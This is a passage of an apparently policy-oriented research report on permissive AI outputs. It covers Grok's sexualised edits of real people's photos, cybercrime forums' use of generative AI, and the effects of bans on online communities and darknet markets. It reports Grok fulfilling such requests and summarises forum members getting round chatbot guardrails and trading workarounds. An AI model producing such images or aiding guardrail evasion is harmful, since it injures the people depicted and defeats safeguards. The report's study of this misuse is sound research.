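The best evidence about what remained comes from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The researchers collected an approximately random sample of 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualising a real person at a user's request. One of the researchers then read all of the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of those analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The practice continued throughout the five weeks,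 and the share rose above 6% on one day.

The 41% share from before the restrictions and the 3% share from after them are not directly comparable. Conger and colleagues counted any sexualised picture of a woman, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok had fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about the trend. The public practice very probably shrank, because the gap is so wide, but by much less than the two percentages suggest.

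What happened in private is unknown. X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, which still made sexual images in late January. CIR found that the website required no login or payment. Some users may have moved there.

### What users could learn from one another

On X, every request to Grok was also a post. Someone too embarrassed to go first could see that hundreds of people had already asked, that Grok had complied and that they had faced few consequences. In Granovetter's terms, each visible request could bring the next person to their threshold. Musk's picture may also have encouraged requests by letting users say they were only joining in a joke.

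Some direct evidence that users taught one another comes from a sample of about 500 posts, which a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin collected and the Guardian reported on. Nearly three-quarters of the posts asked for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added. Users coached one another on what to write and suggested further changes to Grok's pictures.

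CIR's evidence of imitation is weaker. CIR examined 1,625 requests from one hour on 7 January and found that more than half used similar or repeated wording. People may have copied one another, but there are few ways to word a simple request, and a few accounts posted a great deal. CIR also searched by keyword, which would make the requests look more alike.

The requesters do not look like an organised group. CIR traced the 20 most active accounts in its data to at least ten countries, though X's location data can be wrong. Most of the accounts were not new. In Fontana and colleagues' sample, 839 users made the confirmed requests, and 80% of them appeared only once. The other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine users accounted for a fifth. Some of those who appeared once will have made other requests outside the sample.

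None of these users had to earn anyone's trust, pay a maker or accept a maker's conditions. They could learn from strangers, without speaking to them, what to ask for and that asking was tolerated. This was coordination in the narrow sense of settling on what to do, but no study has shown that the requesters stayed in touch or felt loyal to one another, as members of MrDeepFakes apparently did.

Grok's refusals also apparently led some people to pool what they knew. Indicator, a publication about online deception, mentions Telegram users exchanging tips on how to get more convincing results. On 9 January, CIR's analysts needed only 15 minutes to find two workarounds that users had discovered.

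Posting the images publicly also helped opponents of the practice. Women found altered pictures of themselves under their own posts and objected there, and journalists could count the images. X imposed its first restriction ten days after launching the editing feature, whereas MrDeepFakes had operated for about seven years.

### Permissiveness, ease and public display

Grok differed from earlier image tools in three ways: it produced sexualised images of real people on request, was very easy to use, and posted the results publicly by default. These features mostly arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate, but other tools and the later restrictions allow some comparisons.

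| Setting | Permissive | Easy to use | Public by default | What researchers saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, to late 2023 | Yes | No | Yes, on a specialist site | 43,000 videos in five years |
| Commercial undressing sites, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Commissions for bringing in users |
| Grok on X, 31 December to 8 January | Mostly | Yes | Yes | At least 1.8 million sexualised images |
| Grok on X, 9 to 13 January | Mostly | For paying users | Yes | Far fewer images |
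| Grok on X, February and March | Less | For paying users | Yes | About 3% of image conversations |
| Grok's app and website, January | Yes | Yes | No | No public record to count |

Permissiveness alone did not cause the surge. Grok had been fulfilling such requests since at least 17 December, but the number was still in the hundreds on 30 December. Websites that undress people in photographs had also been permissive and easy to use for years. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes such sites paying commissions of up to 50% to people who brought in customers. Grok could spread without paid referrals because X's users were already there and could see the results.

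Ease of access clearly mattered. From 9 to 13 January, Grok still fulfilled many of the same requests and posted the results publicly, but users had to pay, and the number of images fell sharply. Payment also made users easier to identify, which may have deterred some. The novelty was also wearing off and criticism was growing, which could have contributed to the fall.

The main evidence that public display contributed to the surge is timing. The editing feature appeared on 29 December, and the surge followed Musk's post two days later, which suggests that people were responding to a prominent example as well as to the feature. But news of the feature may have needed those two days to spread, and the New Year holiday gave people time to play with it, so the surge might have come without the post. Comparison with the undressing sites does not isolate the effect of display either, because users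 had to find those sites and often pay.

X is much better placed to test whether publicly displaying these requests spread the practice, because it knows which posts each user saw before making a first request. If people who happened to see more requests were more likely to make one, public display probably did spread the practice. Outsiders cannot check this, because X refused Fontana and colleagues' application for data. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the company also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies the effects of algorithms.

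xAI could make another useful comparison using records from Grok's app, which was permissive and easy but private. If app users began requesting sexualised pictures of real people at the same rate as users of X, and at the same time, the public replies probably added little. If requests in the app rose later or much less, that would suggest people on X were following one another's example.

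## Does AI-written content build or weaken trust on criminal forums?

The people who asked Grok for pictures did not have to trust one another, but people who buy stolen passwords or illegal drugs from strangers online have to trust the seller. If the seller takes the money and sends nothing, the buyer cannot sue or go to the police, and probably doesn't know the seller's name. Criminal forums and darknet markets (online markets for illegal goods, reached through software that hides users' identities) therefore need ways to tell reliable criminals from cheats. Several of these rely on what people write, and chatbots have made writing almost effortless.

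### Trust without courts

Traders who cannot use the law have at least four substitutes for it.

- **Ratings.** Buyers rate sellers after each deal, so a seller who cheats one buyer risks losing others.
- **Escrow.** The buyer pays a third party, often the market itself, which passes the money on only when the buyer confirms delivery. This protects the buyer from the seller, but the market's operators could still disappear with everyone's deposits.
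- **Vetting.** Members question an applicant, or ask someone they already know to vouch for him.
- **Proof of skill.** A newcomer posts a working tool, a useful guide or good answers to other people's questions.

Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, used transactions in a darknet drug market to test whether buyers' ratings affected sellers' success. Sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold drugs faster than sellers with poor ratings or none, according to a summary by NSCR, a Dutch institute for crime research. The higher price gives sellers a reason to stay honest, because cheating one buyer could cost them extra income on every later sale. Przepiorka and colleagues conclude that a market can become orderly even if traders have no legal protection and no social ties. The result is striking because buyers in these markets are anonymous and cannot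 inspect the goods before paying, as Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie point out in *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade*.

Groups that swap material without payment can't use prices or escrow in this way. Kloess and van der Bruggen reviewed 21 studies relevant to trust in hidden abuse networks, in a chapter of van der Bruggen's Leiden University thesis, *Child sexual abuse material networks on the darkweb* (2023). Because so few studies had looked at these networks directly, they included research on open websites and other kinds of cybercrime. They found that members get validation, support, advice and material from one another, but face constant threats and know little about whom they can trust.

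These groups depend heavily on conversation. In one study in the review, more than 60% of 234 posts on a message board for men attracted to boys contained social elements. In another, a forum's members built trust by taking part and following set rules, and undercover police officers had to immerse themselves in their roles to remain convincing. Registering is much easier than earning trust. One hidden site had a million registrations when police closed it, but only 3,000 to 4,000 active users, of whom about 100 regularly produced and shared material. Kloess and van der Bruggen warn that the million may include bots, police accounts and repeat registrations.

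### What the Cambridge team read

In March 2026, Hughes and colleagues published what they believe is the first community-scale study of how the cybercrime underground uses generative AI. They searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for words related to AI. They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

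The researchers first ran a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts on similar subjects. It produced 122 topics and left some threads unassigned. None of the 11 topics they identified as being about AI ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. The algorithm probably missed many relevant threads, because it failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI. But even doubled, the counts would be small for such a large collection.

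The team then read 3,203 threads closely. They drew two random samples of 300, one from across the forums and the period and the other from across the topics. They used an open-weight language model to select the other 2,603, which seemed to discuss AI-assisted coding or hacking. Hughes and colleagues say the model's selection would have been wholly misleading by itself, because it made a rare subject look common. In the random samples, they found other uses of AI that were far more widespread.

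The researchers compared what they read with two scenarios. In the more dramatic one, AI agents let one person run an operation that once needed a whole criminal gang. In the milder one, chatbots help more beginners write code, but the business of cybercrime stays much the same. They concluded that even the milder scenario might overstate how much had changed by the end of 2025. Most criminals already relied on ready-made scripts, so a lack of coding skill was not holding them back. AI was most useful in romance fraud and in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money. Daniel Thomas, one of the researchers, told the University of Strathclyde that the experiments were "not yet translating into widespread, step-change capability".

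### Failed products and good company

Until late 2024, sellers advertised "dark AI" on most of the major forums the team studied, claiming that these chatbots had no guardrails and had been trained for crime. Many members asked for free access, but few described doing anything useful with the chatbots. People who said they had developed one famous product eventually withdrew it, complaining about press coverage and admitting that it was just an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could match.

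These products also had a trust problem. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a study of 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. The researchers found short-lived services, disputes over quality, and buyers who worried that the seller was recording what they typed. Such recordings could reveal a buyer's fraud plans to another fraudster.

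A tool that doesn't work can still give people something to do together. Hughes and colleagues found long, excited threads in which members speculated about dark AI and showed one another which topics it would respond to. The threads contained little practical advice, and the researchers interpret them as a shared experience that helped members feel they belonged to a hacker subculture. They also found that newcomers valued the company and identity that came with learning to hack as much as the knowledge itself. One member wrote that he came to the forum for human interaction and could talk to a chatbot elsewhere.

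This is evidence against the idea that a permissive chatbot will make such groups unnecessary, at least for people who want to be hackers as well as make money. But the sample is biased toward that conclusion, because anyone who found a chatbot good enough had no reason to keep posting. Members complained of falling traffic, which they blamed partly on Google's AI summaries, so forums may be losing people who came only for answers, as Stack Overflow did.

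### Guardrails and beginners

Early on, members often got round the guardrails of mainstream chatbots. After late 2024, they complained that new methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally critical of the AI industry, say there is compelling evidence that guardrails slow novices.

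Skilled members had less need to bypass guardrails, because they mostly wanted help with ordinary programming, which mainstream chatbots allow. They could also break a project into innocent-looking steps and correct the mistakes. Beginners often didn't know what to ask for or which part of the code had failed.

The guardrails gave members something to trade, as one would expect if refusals create groups. Members exchanged workarounds, and some sold access to image tools that did what mainstream ones refused to do. In 2023, one seller offered to digitally undress a woman in a photograph for a dollar. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to measure how well guardrails work, since customers who can easily make the pictures themselves have no reason to pay. But a falling price could mean either that guardrails had weakened or that more sellers had learned to make the pictures.

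### When a helpful post costs nothing

Members were much less pleased when AI-written text appeared on the forums. Some people used chatbots to write posts meant to improve their reputations, often long lists explaining basic security concepts. Others recognised the style and mocked them. In one thread, a member accused someone of changing his username and tone and using AI to pose as a cryptocurrency expert. The study that Help Net Security describes found similar complaints across several communities, so the irritation extended beyond the forums in the Cambridge collection.

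Such posts waste readers' time and also make it harder to judge who is skilled. A detailed guide used to suggest that its author knew the subject, because a skilled person could write one much more easily than an unskilled one. Suppose 100 newcomers join a forum, of whom 20 are skilled. Before chatbots, 15 of the skilled newcomers write a good guide, and five of the unskilled copy or fake one. A reader who sees a good guide can be 75% confident that its author is skilled. With chatbots, 60 of the unskilled newcomers post good guides instead of five. Now only 15 of the 75 authors are skilled, or 20%, the same share as among all newcomers. Even if the guides are as good as before, they no longer help readers decide whom to trust.

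Skilled newcomers lose too, because they can't easily stand out. Some may stop writing guides, which would make the forum less useful even to people who don't care about reputation.

How much damage this does depends on what a group asks people to prove. Some forms of evidence remain expensive to fake.

| Method | What a chatbot makes cheap | What remains costly |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after finished deals | The wording of a review | Making the purchases |
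| Escrow | Persuasive messages in a dispute | The money on deposit |
| Vetting by conversation | Fluent answers over weeks or months | A known member's word |
| Proof of skill | Guides and explanations | A tool that works when others test it |

Darknet markets should therefore cope better with AI-written content than forums where people earn trust mainly by talking. Hughes and colleagues saw experienced hackers ridicule a user's AI-assisted attempt to disguise malicious software, because the hackers could judge the method as well as the prose. Hidden abuse networks seem more exposed where they rely on long conversations, and undercover police could use AI to keep a false identity consistent. But many exclusive abuse forums also demand new images, which a chatbot's conversation does not supply.

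Ratings do not remove every worry about AI. *Increased AI Usage in Dark Web Markets Appears to Be Eroding Buyer Confidence*, by Open Measures, describes sellers who automated their operations with AI and prospective buyers who expressed reservations about it. Buyers may reasonably wonder whether anyone will deal with a problem if a machine answers every message. But buyers who express reservations may still buy, so we would need sales figures to tell how many customers these sellers lost.

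AI could also undermine trust in whole forums. The security company ReliaQuest cites reports of AI-generated dark-web forums and expects it to become cheaper for criminals to set up convincing ones. A scammer could fill a site with invented members who praise one another's honesty, then invite real people to deposit money. This is still mostly a prediction, but if such sites become common, newcomers will have good reason to avoid any forum without a long history.

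Forum owners do not always share their members' dislike of machine-written content. Several in the Cambridge study tried to use AI to revive interest in ageing sites, and some introduced chatbots that expanded on news bulletins. Some members approved, although other posts suggested one owner was banning people who criticised him too strongly. Owners may want their sites to look busy to attract visitors, while members need to know which accounts belong to people.

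### How groups can protect themselves

A group has several ways to replace a signal that has become too easy to produce. Hughes and colleagues describe complaints about AI-written posts but no new entry rules, so the effects below are mostly predictions.

Forums could vet members more closely, but a poorly chosen test may make the problem worse. In *Are you experiencing AI based spam?*, the administrator of a lawful forum says that AI-written replies increased after the site raised the reputation people needed to start a discussion. Bots seemed to be posting bland answers to earn reputation. Criminal forums that vet members by post count would have the same problem. They would do better to require something a chatbot cannot supply, such as a record of completed deals, though honest newcomers don't have one yet.

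A forum can also charge for entry. If it costs $300 to join, a trader who expects to earn $1,000 there over two years will pay, but a cheat who expects to steal $200 before moderators ban him will not. The fee also makes it expensive to run many false accounts, since 100 of them would cost $30,000. But a cheat who hopes to steal $500 will still pay, as will a police force. And the fee keeps out curious teenagers with no money, some of whom would have become skilled members later.

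Or members can retreat into smaller circles and admit only people a member already knows. Whoever vouches for a newcomer risks his own reputation. This makes groups harder to join, which should reduce recruitment, but it may leave them better able to act, as Chwe noted of tight circles. A flood of AI-written posts could shrink the open forums where beginners learn and push experienced criminals into groups that are harder for researchers and police to watch.

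### What changed in 2026

The Cambridge study covers only forums that anyone can join, and people who used AI successfully may have kept quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that someone would normally sell tools, services or lessons based on a real advance. They found no serious tools for sale that incorporated language models, and no market for AI agents that could run a criminal business.

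Such markets became more visible in 2026. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes sellers advertising AI-enabled hacking tools that spring, though the security company's researchers did not check whether the tools worked. They also noticed more offers since January to hire or partner with people able to use AI. In October, Pogorelec's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reported that criminals were selling an autonomous hacking tool on forums and powering it with stolen access to AI services.

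AI-assisted attacks increased too. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in them since September. Attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's defences, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks noisy, so they were easy to detect, though it warned that later tools might be stealthier.

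This rise makes the Cambridge findings about capability out of date. It also weakens the reassuring conclusion about guardrails, since guardrails on mainstream chatbots do little to stop someone who has a good model of their own. Forum members complained in 2025 that open-weight models were slow and poor, but the NCSC blames the new attacks partly on "cheap, capable open models" and illegally resold access to commercial ones.

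It is less clear that criminals now coordinate differently. Someone who can direct agents needs fewer accomplices and comes closer to doing a gang's work alone, but may still need other people to supply the software, a model or stolen access. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) likewise describes a criminal AI economy based more on sharing prompts, tools and access than on developing models. Buyers in such an economy still have to decide which sellers to believe. Sophos describes one seller who had earned the community's trust through more than 400 posts and 600 positive reactions over four years. But it also saw new accounts offering access to AI services quickly gain interest and endorsements. Either some buyers will take risks with strangers, or the endorsements are fake.

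*All the Pieces Matter!* (November 2026) sorts activity on an underground fraud forum into six stages, from acquiring skills and tools to carrying out a fraud and taking the money. Of all AI-related content, 62% was in a single section about hacking and 86% was in the early stages. The two stages in which fraudsters commit the fraud and take the money had only eight AI-related items, out of more than 1,000. AI first came up in those stages 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

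People on this forum therefore mostly discussed AI while learning and preparing. They may also have used it often for the fraud itself, since someone with a profitable scheme has good reason not to describe it. The study also found that posts about AI drew unusually strong engagement in a stage where they were rare, and that engagement was generally lower where AI was a common subject. Novelty probably explains some of this. If so, talking about AI is a poor long-term way for a newcomer to attract attention.

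The change looks much larger in security companies' figures. Gibson (2026), in *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream*, reports that the firm Flashpoint tracked more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits, and Pogorelec reports a 67% increase in discussion of AI agents. Hughes and colleagues caution that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends. Post counts are also less informative now that some posts may be machine-written.

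Records from attackers' own computers could help researchers study silent users, who never post on a forum. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed logs that the security company Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers, containing the prompts they had given to commercial AI tools. To learn about coordination, researchers would need to match such logs with messages between people and see whether attackers ask one another for less help once they start using AI.

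For now, the hiring offers are a reason to doubt that AI has made other criminals unnecessary, since nobody would pay a specialist if everyone could use AI well alone. But Palmer reports in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (2026) that some people who sell their skills on the forums expect AI to take work from them. If they are right, demand for AI specialists may not last either, because better tools would let their customers do without them.

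## What bans do to the communities around a site, a group or a drug

Police and internet companies sometimes close a forum or market outright, which helps test the main dispute about permissive outputs. Closing the places where harmful groups meet should shrink those groups if openness helps them form. If restriction hardens groups, a closure should leave fewer but more extreme members.

The average member of a community can become more extreme after a ban without any individual hardening, because the mildest members may leave first. Suppose a forum has 80 casual members who each write one hateful post a week and 20 committed members who each write ten. A ban drives away 70 of the casual members and ten of the committed ones. The average rises from 2.8 hateful posts per member to 5.5, although nobody has changed and the total has fallen from 280 posts to 110. To learn whether a ban makes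 people worse, researchers have to follow the same people before and after it, and also look for displacement, the movement of people or trade to another place.

### Two communities that left Reddit

In 2015, Reddit adopted a policy against harassment and banned several communities, including one that mocked fat people. Members founded replacement communities, but Reddit quickly banned those too, as *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021) recounts. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) found that some members left Reddit and that those who stayed used less hate speech than before. Saleem and Ruths (2018) studied the same bans in *The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* and also found that attempts to rebuild on Reddit failed. Neither study covered what members did on other sites.

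*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. One was a community of self-described "involuntary celibates", which Reddit banned in November 2017. The other was a community of Donald Trump's supporters, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The study used posts from the 120 days before and after each move.

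| | Trump supporters, before | Trump supporters, after | Involuntary celibates, before | Involuntary celibates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
| Posts | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |

Both communities lost many people, but the celibates posted more than before. That comparison understates the ban's effect, because the celibates' community had been growing fast and would probably have grown further on Reddit. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues allowed for earlier trends, they found that daily posts fell by more than half in both communities when they moved, then climbed again. Some of the Trump supporters' later growth coincided with the protests after George Floyd's killing. The fitted trend for newcomers to the celibates' community fell from about 225 a day to about ten and stayed there.

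People who moved also posted more on average than Reddit members had, but the bans don't seem to have made them more active. The researchers matched usernames across the old and new sites and identified 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 celibates. These people had already been unusually active on Reddit, and typically posted less after moving. The most active quarter cut their posting to roughly a quarter of its previous level, though some of that fall would have happened anyway, since people who have been posting unusually often tend to slow down.

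The evidence on severity is mixed. The researchers used a Google model to score the toxicity of posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets. Among Trump supporters, the share of these posts rated highly toxic rose by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of just over 2%. It also rose by about a third among the matched users, so the departure of milder members cannot explain the whole increase. Among the celibates, toxicity did not change significantly, though matched users wrote about 10% more hostile words.

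Even the Trump supporters may not have become more extreme in their private views. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that toxicity rose because Reddit's moderators were no longer there to restrain it. If so, the move let people say what they had held back, as in Kuran's model.

### Followers who lose their leaders

Facebook has sometimes removed the leaders of hate organisations while leaving their followers, which lets researchers observe the people left behind. *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023) studied six removals, each of which took down several hundred core members at once. Both researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and had daily records for 26,359 people who had seen or responded to the removed members' posts. Because the removals happened at different times, the researchers could compare an audience that had just lost its leaders with audiences that had not yet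 lost theirs.

Followers had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful posts or other items a day, and saw nearly half an item fewer after a removal. They saw less hateful content even when the researchers excluded everything the removed members had written, so they had not fully replaced it with hateful material from others. But the quarter who had viewed the organisation's posts most saw and wrote more hateful content than before, and interacted more with one another. Within two months this backlash had reversed, and they too were seeing and writing less than they would have without the removal.

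The records covered only Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi argue that if the closest followers had been able to join the organisation elsewhere, they would have become less active on Facebook immediately. But people can use two platforms at once, and the later fall in their Facebook activity might mean that they had found a new meeting place by then. Meta does not share the individual records, so outsiders cannot check them.

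Followers can also stay in touch while posting less hate. In August 2018, Twitter removed the accounts of a far-right American group known for street confrontations. In *Subdued but Unbroken*, Zhong and Zhang analysed more than 12 million tweets that about 9,000 of its supporters posted from a year before the removal to a year after. They measured whether supporters still produced content together, retweeted one another, shared the same links and identified with the group. Cohesion stayed largely intact, and the removal may have led supporters to look for wider networks.

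A larger purge affected people well beyond the banned groups. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) tracked 1,778 accounts belonging to survey participants and inferred the users' politics from the news sites they linked to. Users moved away from the political centre immediately, then drifted back over the following year. Comparable Reddit accounts did not show this pattern. Most of the Twitter accounts belonged to ordinary users, but the sequence resembles the one on Facebook, with an angry reaction that faded.

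### Platforms with looser rules

A banned group has more options when other platforms will take it. *Safe havens for hate* (Mitts, 2025) studies how groups exploit differences between platforms' rules. It uses data on more than a hundred militant and hate organisations across many platforms, according to the author's university page (Columbia SIPA, *Tamar Mitts*). The book finds that uneven rules create havens where banned groups can organise, launch campaigns and mobilise supporters. According to a review of the book (Kirkus Reviews, *Safe Havens for Hate*), a group usually establishes itself on a platform such as Facebook and moves to a more lenient one, such as Telegram, when Facebook acts against it, by which time it has often done its damage.

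Mitts also discusses how groups change their messages to reach a mass audience. A group could keep lawful, entertaining material on a strict platform and put everything else on a lenient one, much as participants in the Google-led workshops described. AI makes the lawful material easier to produce. If every platform adopted the same rules, groups would gain less from moving, but a single platform that refused could become a haven for all of them. Regulation does not solve this problem either. *Whack-a-Mole No More* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2025), a review of Mitts's book, notes that governments have concentrated on the largest companies while extremists exploit gaps in the rules.

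Closing a site may achieve little when there are close substitutes. Parler, a social network with few rules, was offline for about six weeks after Google, Apple and Amazon cut off its services following the Capitol attack. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data on the online activity of 112,705 Americans. Activity on other fringe networks grew enough that total fringe activity rose while Parler was down. Twitter also purged accounts that week, which may have contributed to the rise.

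A ban can also make people more likely to stay with the alternative. Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023), in *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, compared two groups of users on Gettr, another lightly moderated network. One group had been banned from Twitter, and the other was active on both networks. The groups posted similar content, but the banned users were more likely to stay on Gettr.

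Forums that survive an attack may keep their most committed members. HackerNoon's *How hard is it to deplatform online hate communities* reproduces research, apparently by Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, on a hate forum that campaigners tried to force offline. The forum had outages for several weeks, then recovered when the campaigners lost interest. Its activity and traffic fell by about half. Roughly 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core members. The publicity also attracted newcomers, who became more toxic during their first few weeks. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) found that a conspiracist community on Reddit withstood a ban better than a hateful one.

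### Sellers who lose their market

Darknet markets let researchers measure trade as well as talk, because buyers usually leave public feedback after a purchase. In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several of these markets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do police crackdowns disrupt drug cryptomarkets?*, tracked five of the largest from January 2014 to March 2015. Police closed three of the five and left two running.

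Very few sellers visibly moved. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling under a recognisable name on the two markets that remained open four weeks later, and 8% after 12 weeks. The operation apparently also frightened sellers who were already on those two markets. Only 75% of them were still selling after four weeks, though some of the others would have stopped anyway, and a few came back later.

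The trade still recovered. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even on the two surviving markets, then rose well above their level before the operation. By March, those two had almost as many active sellers as all five markets had in October. Prices barely changed, although economists expect drug dealers to charge more when their risks increase. For a while, buyers bought from fewer sellers, presumably the ones they trusted most.

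Missing sellers may have quit, started selling offline, moved to smaller markets or changed their names. The data come from incomplete weekly snapshots and do not show which of these happened. But buyers did not need the old sellers to return, because others took their place.

In July 2017, police tried to damage trust as well as close markets. American authorities shut down AlphaBay without announcing it. Many of its users fled to a smaller market, Hansa, which Dutch police were secretly running. The police turned off the encryption of private messages and collected customers' addresses. After 27 days in control, they closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

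*Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examined all 220 sellers who joined another market, Dream Market, that July and August. Half had sold on AlphaBay but not Hansa, 8% had sold on both, and only 2% had sold on Hansa alone. The researchers could not trace any history for the other 40%. Traceable arrivals from AlphaBay jumped soon after it closed, while untraceable sellers kept arriving after the police revealed that they had run Hansa. Van Wegberg and Verburgh think many of the untraceable sellers had abandoned their old identities, losing the reputations that brought in customers.

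That is plausible, but some of the untraceable sellers may have been new. Hansa was also much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer sellers could have come from it. Two-thirds of the 131 traceable sellers had kept both their username and the cryptographic key that proves who they are.

Sellers can now carry their reputations between markets more easily. The drug market Archetyp encouraged sellers to publish signed messages that linked their new accounts to their old ones. When it went offline in June 2025, sellers reappeared on forums within hours, proved who they were and began moving to other markets, according to *An archetypal drug market* by the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime. The paper describes this recovery as faster and larger than those after earlier closures. A police operation that makes sellers afraid to keep their identities therefore seems more promising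 than one that only shuts down a website.

### When legal highs became illegal

Governments can also ban a product. Until 2016, British shops openly sold "legal highs", new and legal drugs that imitated illegal ones. When Parliament banned one, chemists often altered the formula slightly and sold the result. To end this, Parliament passed the Psychoactive Substances Act, which from 26 May 2016 banned the supply of almost any mind-altering substance, with exemptions such as alcohol and medicines.

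The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that open sale of the banned drugs largely stopped. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling them and 31 that had closed. Of 104 British websites that had sold them, 68 closed or stopped selling by the time the ban began, 17 said they had moved elsewhere in the EU and 19 stayed active. Only three of those 19 were still running in August 2017.

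Some of the trade moved to the street. In Manchester, dealers appeared almost immediately, often near the old shops. A few online sellers moved to the darknet, where sales by British sellers dipped around the time of the ban and then grew faster than the EU total. Reports from drug workers and users suggested that the drugs had become more expensive and harder to find. But new substances kept appearing in Britain, perhaps because chemists were still trying to get round other countries' laws.

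Far fewer people used them after the ban. In the national crime survey, the number of adults under 60 in England and Wales who had taken one in the past year fell from about 244,000 before the ban to 143,000 the next year and 121,000 the year after. Among people aged 16 to 24, the share fell from 2.6% to 1.2%.

The ban apparently reduced use by making the drugs harder to get, rather than because their illegality put people off. Nearly all the decline was among people who also took other illegal drugs, and who presumably had few objections to breaking drug laws. Among those who took no other illegal drugs, use stayed at 0.1%. The Home Office therefore thinks lower availability and higher prices were more likely causes than illegality itself.

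The results were worse for people not covered by the household survey. Use remained widespread in prisons and rose in some, and homeless people in some areas kept using the drugs as before. Some vulnerable users switched to older drugs such as heroin, though nobody knows how many. Samples also became more potent, but potency was rising worldwide. Deaths linked to the drugs fell in England and Wales and rose significantly in Scotland.

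The ban covered the whole country at once, so the review had no comparison group. Police had also begun closing shops before the ban started, and the department was assessing its own policy. In a later review, *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016*, Humphries (2022) is more critical and points to a gap between politically convenient legislation and real reductions in harm.

### Size, severity and recovery

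A ban can succeed by one measure and fail by another.

| What was closed or banned | Size | Severity | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Reddit communities | 52% and 87% fewer people posting | More toxic posts in one community | Posting largely recovered within four months, but membership did not |
| Hate organisations' leaders on Facebook | Followers interacted less with one another | More hate from the closest followers at first | The backlash reversed within two months |
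| Three darknet markets in 2014 | Sales and sellers fell | Not measured | Sales began to rebound after nine weeks |
| Legal highs in Britain | About half as many adult users after two years | More potent drugs, perhaps for other reasons | No recovery in adult use by early 2018 |

The effects of a ban or police operation can look very different after three months than after one. One month of data would have suggested that Facebook had enraged the organisations' closest followers and that police had badly damaged the darknet drug trade, but neither conclusion would have been right by the third month.

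The evidence that bans shrink communities is stronger than the evidence that they harden the members who stay. Casual members leave because they can easily do something else, whereas drug buyers still want drugs and can find another seller. Hardening appeared in only some groups and sometimes faded. However, none of these studies measured violence by the people who stayed, and if even a few of them became more dangerous, that could outweigh a large fall in numbers.

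### A model that people have already downloaded

Closing a site affects all its members at once because they all depend on it, whereas people who have already downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies after it is withdrawn.

Legal highs are a closer comparison, since Parliament banned a product that people could still make. But drug users run out of what they buy and have to find more, so a shortage eventually affects them. A model does not run out, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the higher prices and lower availability that apparently reduced drug use would have little effect on someone who already has a copy.

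Removing a model from popular download sites could still reduce the number of new users, much as closing the shops did, because people who are only curious may not bother to search for it. Committed users are more likely to have kept copies, so the remaining users might be more dangerous on average even if the ban made no individual more dangerous. Their copies would gradually fall behind newer models, but that matters little to a group that only wants crude propaganda pictures.

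Chatbots that run on a company's own computers are more like websites. The company can change the chatbots' output for every user at once, as X did when it restricted Grok's account. Users may then look for a more permissive service, as banned groups look for a more lenient platform.

Platforms can still remove the groups that share an open-weight model's output. AI might help such a group rebuild by filling an empty new site with posts and pictures, though the involuntary celibates who left Reddit filled theirs without AI. Their new site soon had more posts than the old one but lacked newcomers.

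## What the evidence means for releasing an AI capability

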